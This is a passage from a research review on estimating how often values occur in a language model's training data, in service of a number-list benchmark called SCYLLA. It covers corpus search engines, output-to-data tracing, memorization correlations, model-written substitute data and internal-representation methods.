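The closest published comparison is in *Toward LLMs Beyond English-Centric Development* (2026), which estimates the mix of languages in a model's training data from text the model generates. The researchers checked these estimates against samples from the real corpora of OLMo-1B and two Japanese-developed LLM-jp models, and against the published language mix for Llama 2. They used the Kendall rank correlation, which measures how often two rankings put a pair of items in the same order. The correlation was slightly lower for the LLM-jp models, perhaps because the researchers could only approximate the language mix of their training corpus. A second run with a different random seed gave similar estimates for Llama 2.

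This supports the general idea behind SCYLLA, but languages are a fairly easy case. English can be hundreds of times more common than another language in a corpus, so a model could rank the two correctly while getting many smaller differences wrong. The frequencies of the numbers 37 and 38, for example, probably differ much less.

*Detection and Measurement of Syntactic Templates in Generated Text* (2024) compared sentence patterns, such as an adjective and a noun followed by a preposition, in OLMo's output and in its training data, Dolma. A random sample of 10 billion tokens from Dolma contained 75% of the patterns that OLMo used repeatedly. These patterns were more common in the corpus than randomly chosen sequences, so what OLMo frequently writes tends to be common in its training data. SCYLLA also depends on the reverse, that what a model doesn't write is less common, which this study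 didn't test.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison of state names covered rare values too, but not in the model's own training data.

### Searching a corpus of trillions of tokens

Counting was once a major obstacle to the direct test, but better search tools have made it much easier. Liu, Min and colleagues (2024), in *Infini-gram*, presented a search engine that counts phrases of any length in very large corpora. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in the alphabetical or numerical order of the text that starts there. For a corpus consisting only of 5 7 5 9 5 7, the list would be:

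| Order | Starting position | Text from that position on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 7 |
| 2 | 1 | 5 7 5 9 5 7 |
| 3 | 3 | 5 9 5 7 |
| 4 | 6 | 7 |
| 5 | 2 | 7 5 9 5 7 |
| 6 | 4 | 9 5 7 |

All occurrences of a phrase are next to each other in this list. The phrase "5 7" starts the first two rows, so it occurs twice. The engine only has to find the first and last matching rows, halving the search range at each step. Even for 1.4 trillion tokens, that takes about 40 steps.

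Liu and colleagues indexed RedPajama, a corpus of that size, in about two days on one machine with 128 processor cores. The index takes up about 10 terabytes. A search takes less than 20 milliseconds on average, so a tester could count how often each number from 0 to 9,999 appears in under four minutes. The researchers also offer free online searches of RedPajama, Dolma, the Pile and another web corpus, C4, so most testers wouldn't need to build an index.

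They used the engine to compare model output with the Pile. They gave several models the first 50 tokens of documents and had them generate the rest. When a model always chose the most probable next token, its text shared longer passages with the corpus than human writing did. Nucleus sampling, which draws at random from the more probable tokens, produced the overlap closest to that of human writing. A tester who elicits examples at a very low temperature may therefore get more copied fragments and less variety.

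*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) extended the search engine to trace an OLMo model's output back to its training data. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the program splits the output into tokens and, from the start of each word, looks for the longest passage that also occurs in the corpus. It then adjusts the boundaries so that they don't cut words in half, and drops any match inside a longer one. In a short biography of Celine Dion, for instance, one match was "performing at a young age and gained".

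OLMoTrace could help a tester check whether a model copied its example lists. But a match shows only that the same text exists in the corpus, and small changes can hide a source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on programs with renamed variables. Each new name interrupted a match, leaving short fragments that many documents shared. OLMoTrace did well on passages of seven tokens, but on passages of more than 15 tokens, its score for ranking the true source first was 29.7 to 45.3 points below that of a competing method. Changing one number in the middle of a list would break up a match in the same way.

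### Counting a number in the context of a task

A fast search still counts every 37, whether it is in a list or a price. It can also count parts of longer numbers. If a tokenizer splits 7341 into 734 and 1, a search for the token 734 will find 7341 too.

*Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* (2024) avoided this by searching Dolma for each number with a space on both sides. That was reasonable for numbers in ordinary sentences, but it would fail for SCYLLA. In [12, 45, 7, 89], every number has a comma or bracket next to it, so the search would miss all four. A tester has to choose search terms that match how the numbers appear in the task.

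One option is to count only documents that contain both a number and a word such as "sort". Infini-gram allows such combined searches, but in a long document the number and the word may be unrelated. In *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) counted two terms together only if they appeared in the same training sequence, the stretch of text that a model processes at one time. Searching about 2 trillion tokens for some 10,000 terms took them about a day on 900 processors.

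For SCYLLA, it would probably be better to scan a random sample of documents for runs of at least four whole numbers separated by commas, and count only the numbers in those runs. The sample would have to be large, because a number that makes up 1 in 100,000 list elements would occur only about ten times in a million elements. The count would still include numbers that nobody needs to sort, such as lottery results and the page references in an index. The tester could publish results for several counting rules to show how much the choice of rule matters.

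These counts could also replace elicitation. *Language Model Probabilities are Not Calibrated in Numeric Contexts* used Dolma for models whose developers hadn't published their training data. *Supposedly Equivalent Facts That Aren't?* (2025) tried counts of names in Dolma as a guide to Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5. Nobody outside the companies knows how much of Dolma these models were trained on, but the same numbers are likely to be common in different web corpora. For numbers, counts from Dolma may well be a better guide than asking an instruction-tuned model. Elicitation is more useful when the relevant material is hard to find in public text.

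### Output probabilities and task-specific frequencies

*Generalization v.s. Memorization* (Wang, Antoniades et al., 2024; ICLR 2025) studied how closely a model's outputs follow the frequencies in its training data. It used Pythia models with up to 12 billion parameters, trained on the Pile, and OLMo models, trained on Dolma.

Instead of counting single phrases, they counted pairs consisting of a phrase from a question and a related phrase from its answer. For translation, a pair might be an expression in French and its English equivalent. A separate model that measures similarity in meaning selected the pairs. If x is the phrase from the question and y the phrase from the answer, the estimated probability is:

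P(y | x) = number of documents with both x and y / number of occurrences of x

The researchers compared these estimates with the probabilities the language model gave the same answer phrases. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if both sets of numbers rank the phrases identically and 0 if the rankings are unrelated. They called this correlation distributional memorization.

| Task | Correlation | Change in larger models |
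|---|---|---|
| Trivia questions (TriviaQA) | Above 0.35 | Higher |
| Exam questions that need knowledge (MMLU) | Above 0.25 | Lower |
| Exam questions that need reasoning (MMLU) | Lower for short phrases, similar for longer ones | Lower |
| Translation (WMT) | Not significant | More phrase pairs that never occur in the Pile |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Not significant | Rankings agree less |

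Even for trivia questions, the correlation was modest. The pairs also predicted the models' probabilities at least as well as a method based on the longest matching text, which supports the idea of counting in context. The researchers also estimated how much individual training documents influenced the models' answers. Documents containing both phrases had more influence than those containing only the answer phrase.

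They then had GPT-4o rewrite the instructions for two of the tasks with either more common or less common phrases. OLMo-7B answered 36.4% of the trivia questions correctly with the more common phrases and 29.8% with the less common ones. On the mathematics questions, it scored 2.5% and 3.1%. The difference in mathematics is too small to show much, and the models could hardly answer those questions at all.

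These results are only indirect evidence about SCYLLA, because Wang and colleagues studied answers, while SCYLLA elicits inputs. A model may solve a mathematics problem without relying on how often the answer occurs in its training data, yet choose familiar numbers when asked to invent a problem. Even so, a tester shouldn't assume that a model's probabilities follow training frequencies equally well for every kind of text.

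### How much training text lies near a question

A question can be familiar even if none of its exact phrases occurs in the training data. Kirchenbauer and colleagues therefore measured how many similar passages there are. They used a model that turns each passage into a point in space, placing passages with similar meanings close together. The density at a question x is the average closeness of the n training passages:

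density(x) = (1/n) × Σ K(distance between x and passage i)

The function K gives nearby passages more weight. A common choice is K(d) = exp(−d²/2h²), where the bandwidth h controls how quickly the weight falls with distance d. At a distance of 0.5, a passage has a weight of 0.61 if h is 0.5, but only about 0.000004 if h is 0.1. A small bandwidth therefore mostly detects near-copies.

In their first experiment, the researchers chose 1,000 of the 14,042 test questions in MMLU, a collection of exam questions, and added rewordings of them to the training set. They then trained Llama 2 7B on different versions of this set. The model's accuracy on the 1,000 questions rose as they added more rewordings, and it rose further when they included exact copies. The density measure detected the additions and predicted the improvement.

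Their experiment with ordinary training data gave less clear results. They measured Pythia 6.9B's performance on 10,000 passages from the Pile, the MMLU questions, and 10,000 questions from another collection, and compared it with the density of the Pile around each text. Calculating the density from every passage in the Pile would have been too slow, so they used the 1,000 passages nearest to each text and a random sample of 10,000 others. When they calculated density from the nearest passages alone, the model predicted text in denser regions slightly better. When they used only the random passages, the relationship reversed.

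Even with the full training data, how familiar a text is depends on how you define familiarity. A text may be close to a few passages but far from most of the corpus, or the other way round.

The method would also need a different distance for number lists, one that compares the numbers themselves. A model that places text by meaning would probably put [12, 45, 7, 89] and [7341, 2086, 958, 6617] close together, because both are short lists of numbers. The density would then be similar for SCYLLA's familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

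### Model-written text as a replacement for training data

Researchers in other areas also need training data they can't get, and some use text written by the model instead. They usually judge this text by whether it works, without comparing it with the original data.

One use is to prevent catastrophic forgetting, in which a model loses earlier skills when it learns new ones. Developers can reduce this by mixing old training examples with the new ones, which is called rehearsal. Huang, Cui and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Catastrophic Forgetting in Large Language Models with Self-Synthesized Rehearsal*, had the model write the old examples. Their method has three steps:

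1. Show the base model two examples of an earlier task and have it write new ones.
2. Have the latest version of the model replace the answers.
3. Sort the examples into 20 groups by similarity and keep those closest to the centre of each group.

The researchers trained three models on five language tasks, one after another, in three different orders. They measured how closely the final answers overlapped with reference answers, on a scale from 0 to 100:

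| Old examples used | Llama-2-7b | Llama-2-7b-chat | Alpaca-7b |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.03 | 32.30 | 32.75 |
| Random 1% of the real examples | 49.67 | 50.15 | 49.90 |
| Random 10% of the real examples | 50.32 | 50.52 | 50.59 |
| Examples written by the model | 52.16 | 52.58 | 52.20 |
| All tasks learned together | 53.05 | 52.81 | 52.79 |

The model-written examples worked better than the real ones, but that isn't evidence that they matched the real frequencies. A random sample of the real examples already has those frequencies, apart from chance, so the advantage must have come from something else. Perhaps the answers came from the latest version of the model, so training on them required few changes. The third step also removes unusual examples on purpose, which would change the frequencies even if the model had reproduced them perfectly.

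The method wasn't completely independent of the real data either, because the researchers took the first step's examples from 1% of each task's training data, or 20 of 2,000 examples. *Improved Supervised Fine-Tuning for Large Language Models to Mitigate Catastrophic Forgetting* (2025) uses a related approach to rebuild a model's general instruction data, much as Magpie collects realistic user messages.

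Another use is compression, which makes a model smaller or reduces the computation it needs. Quantization stores the model's weights less precisely, while pruning removes the less important ones. Both methods usually need calibration data, a small sample of text used to identify which parts of the model matter most. Developers normally use web text as a substitute for the training data. In *Self-calibration for Language Model Quantization and Pruning*, Williams, Chrysostomou and Aletras (2024) instead let each model write its own calibration text, giving it only the marker for the start of a document.

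They tested five models with four compression methods. In 17 of the 20 combinations, the model's own text worked at least as well as both other kinds of artificial text, which were random tokens and a collection written by a larger model. These are the average accuracies, in per cent, for Phi-2, a small Microsoft model that scored 65.8% before compression:

| Compression method | Web text (C4) | Phi-2's own text | Random tokens |
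|---|---|---|---|
| AWQ (quantization) | 65.4 | 65.4 | 64.5 |
| GPTQ (quantization) | 64.7 | 65.0 | 64.3 |
| SparseGPT (pruning) | 54.3 | 56.4 | 50.1 |
| Wanda (pruning) | 50.4 | 51.5 | 47.0 |

With quantization, even random tokens score less than one percentage point below web text, so a good result there is weak evidence that a text closely matches the training data. Pruning is a better test. Of the five models, Phi-2 showed the biggest advantage for its own text over C4 with both pruning methods. GPT-3.5 generated much of Phi-2's training data, so Phi-2's own text may well resemble that data more than web pages do. But for Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, real text was usually as good or better.

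Williams and colleagues also found that the models' own text was generally less varied than real text. They measured how quickly token frequency falls with rank. If the frequency of the token ranked r is proportional to 1/rˢ, then s was 1.24 for Llama 3.1's own text and 1.16 for C4. At those values, the 1,000th most common token, relative to the most common one, would be about 58% as frequent in Llama's text as in C4. C4 isn't Llama's actual training data, so the comparison is indirect, but the result fits the earlier evidence that models underproduce less common material.

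The success of rehearsal and self-calibration shows that model-written text keeps useful features of the training data. However, SCYLLA needs the text to include every familiar value, because each omission causes an error. Calibration text can omit many rare values and still show which parts of a model to keep.

### Estimates that use probabilities or internal data

A tester who has more than a text interface can estimate familiarity in other ways:

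| Method | Access needed | What it estimates | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Elicited examples | Text interface | Which values the model writes when asked | Depends on the prompt and on instruction tuning |
| Likelihood of an input | Output probabilities | How predictable the input is | An input can be predictable without being common |
| Internal representations of facts | Weights, and another model with public data | How often a name or term occurs | Large errors, and no results for number lists |
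| Changes in the weights | Weights from before and after later training | Text that has a similar training effect | Doesn't recover frequencies or the original pretraining data |
| Sparse autoencoder | Internal activity, and a trained autoencoder | How unusual the model's internal activity is | Depends on the autoencoder's own training data |

The likelihood of an input is the probability a model gives to the whole text, which is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Using likelihood avoids the randomness of sampling, and a tester can calculate it for any list, including ones the model would never write. But a list that counts up in sevens from 213 soon becomes easy to predict, even if nobody has written it before. Its high likelihood would come from generalization, which SCYLLA is meant to separate from familiarity.

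Merullo and colleagues looked for a better estimate inside the model. They studied facts such as "Miles Davis plays the trumpet", for which a simple linear calculation can sometimes convert the model's internal representation of "Miles Davis" into that of "trumpet". They tested the calculation on different types of fact in OLMo and GPT-J. It worked consistently once the two terms had appeared together in the training data an average of about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B and 2,000 times for GPT-J.

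The researchers then trained a statistical model that uses how well the linear calculation works to predict how often a term occurs in the training data. For the second term in a fact, such as "trumpet", about 70% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count. Predictions based only on the language model's accuracy and its probabilities for the correct answers were hardly better than guessing. This is some evidence against using likelihood to estimate frequency, although the researchers measured the probability of recalling a fact, not of a whole input.

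The method partly carried over to a model it hadn't been fitted to. When the researchers fitted it on OLMo and tested it on GPT-J, 65% of the predictions were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 31% for always guessing the average. When they fitted it on GPT-J and tested it on OLMo, the figures were 49% and 41%. Some errors were huge. The method predicted 974,550 occurrences of the constellation Boötes, but the true count was 2,817. For Princess Diana, it predicted 5,826 from the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 from the fact that she was Prince Harry's mother, while the true count was 27,094.

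Predictions of how often two terms occur together were barely better than the baseline. This is the more relevant result for SCYLLA, because a number's context also matters there.

*Approximating Language Model Training Data from Weights* (Morris, Yin and colleagues, 2025) addresses a different problem. Developers often release a model's weights from before and after a later round of training, but not the data used in that round. For each passage in a public collection, the researchers calculated how training on it would change the original weights. They then selected passages that together would move those weights towards the final ones.

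In one experiment, the researchers trained GPT-2 to sort news articles into four categories, then looked for Wikipedia passages that could replace those articles as training data. A model trained on 1,000 random passages reached 65.6% accuracy, while one trained on 1,000 selected passages reached 80.1%, compared with 88.3% for the real articles. Yet the selected passages were hardly more similar to the real articles than the random ones were. Their measured distance from the articles was 1.07, compared with 1.11 for the random passages and 0.685 for genuine training examples. The method found text that was useful for training but didn't recover what the original looked like, so a tester couldn't use it to estimate how often particular values occurred.

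Suresh and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that breaks a model's internal activity into many features, only a few of which are normally active at once. When every word in a story contained a typo, their small model activated nearly 30% more features than it did for clean text. They combined two signs of unfamiliar input into one score:

score = reconstruction error / s + Σ zᵢ × ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

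The first part is the autoencoder's error in reproducing the model's activity, divided by s, the typical error during its training. The second part adds up the active features, where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and pᵢ is how often it was active in the autoencoder's training data. A feature active 1% of the time has a weight of ln(99), or about 4.6, and one active half the time has a weight of 0.

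A tester with access to an open model could calculate this score for SCYLLA's familiar and unfamiliar lists. Equal scores would be a reason to doubt that the unfamiliar lists really are unfamiliar to the model. A difference would be harder to interpret, because longer numbers could activate extra features for reasons unrelated to familiarity. The score also depends on the autoencoder's training data. For Llama 3.1 8B, Suresh and colleagues used an autoencoder trained on a million chat conversations, so a feature could count as rare because people seldom discuss its subject with chatbots, even if that subject is common in Llama's own training data.

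Language models can reproduce training text word for word, which is evidence that a passage was in the data but doesn't show how common its elements were.
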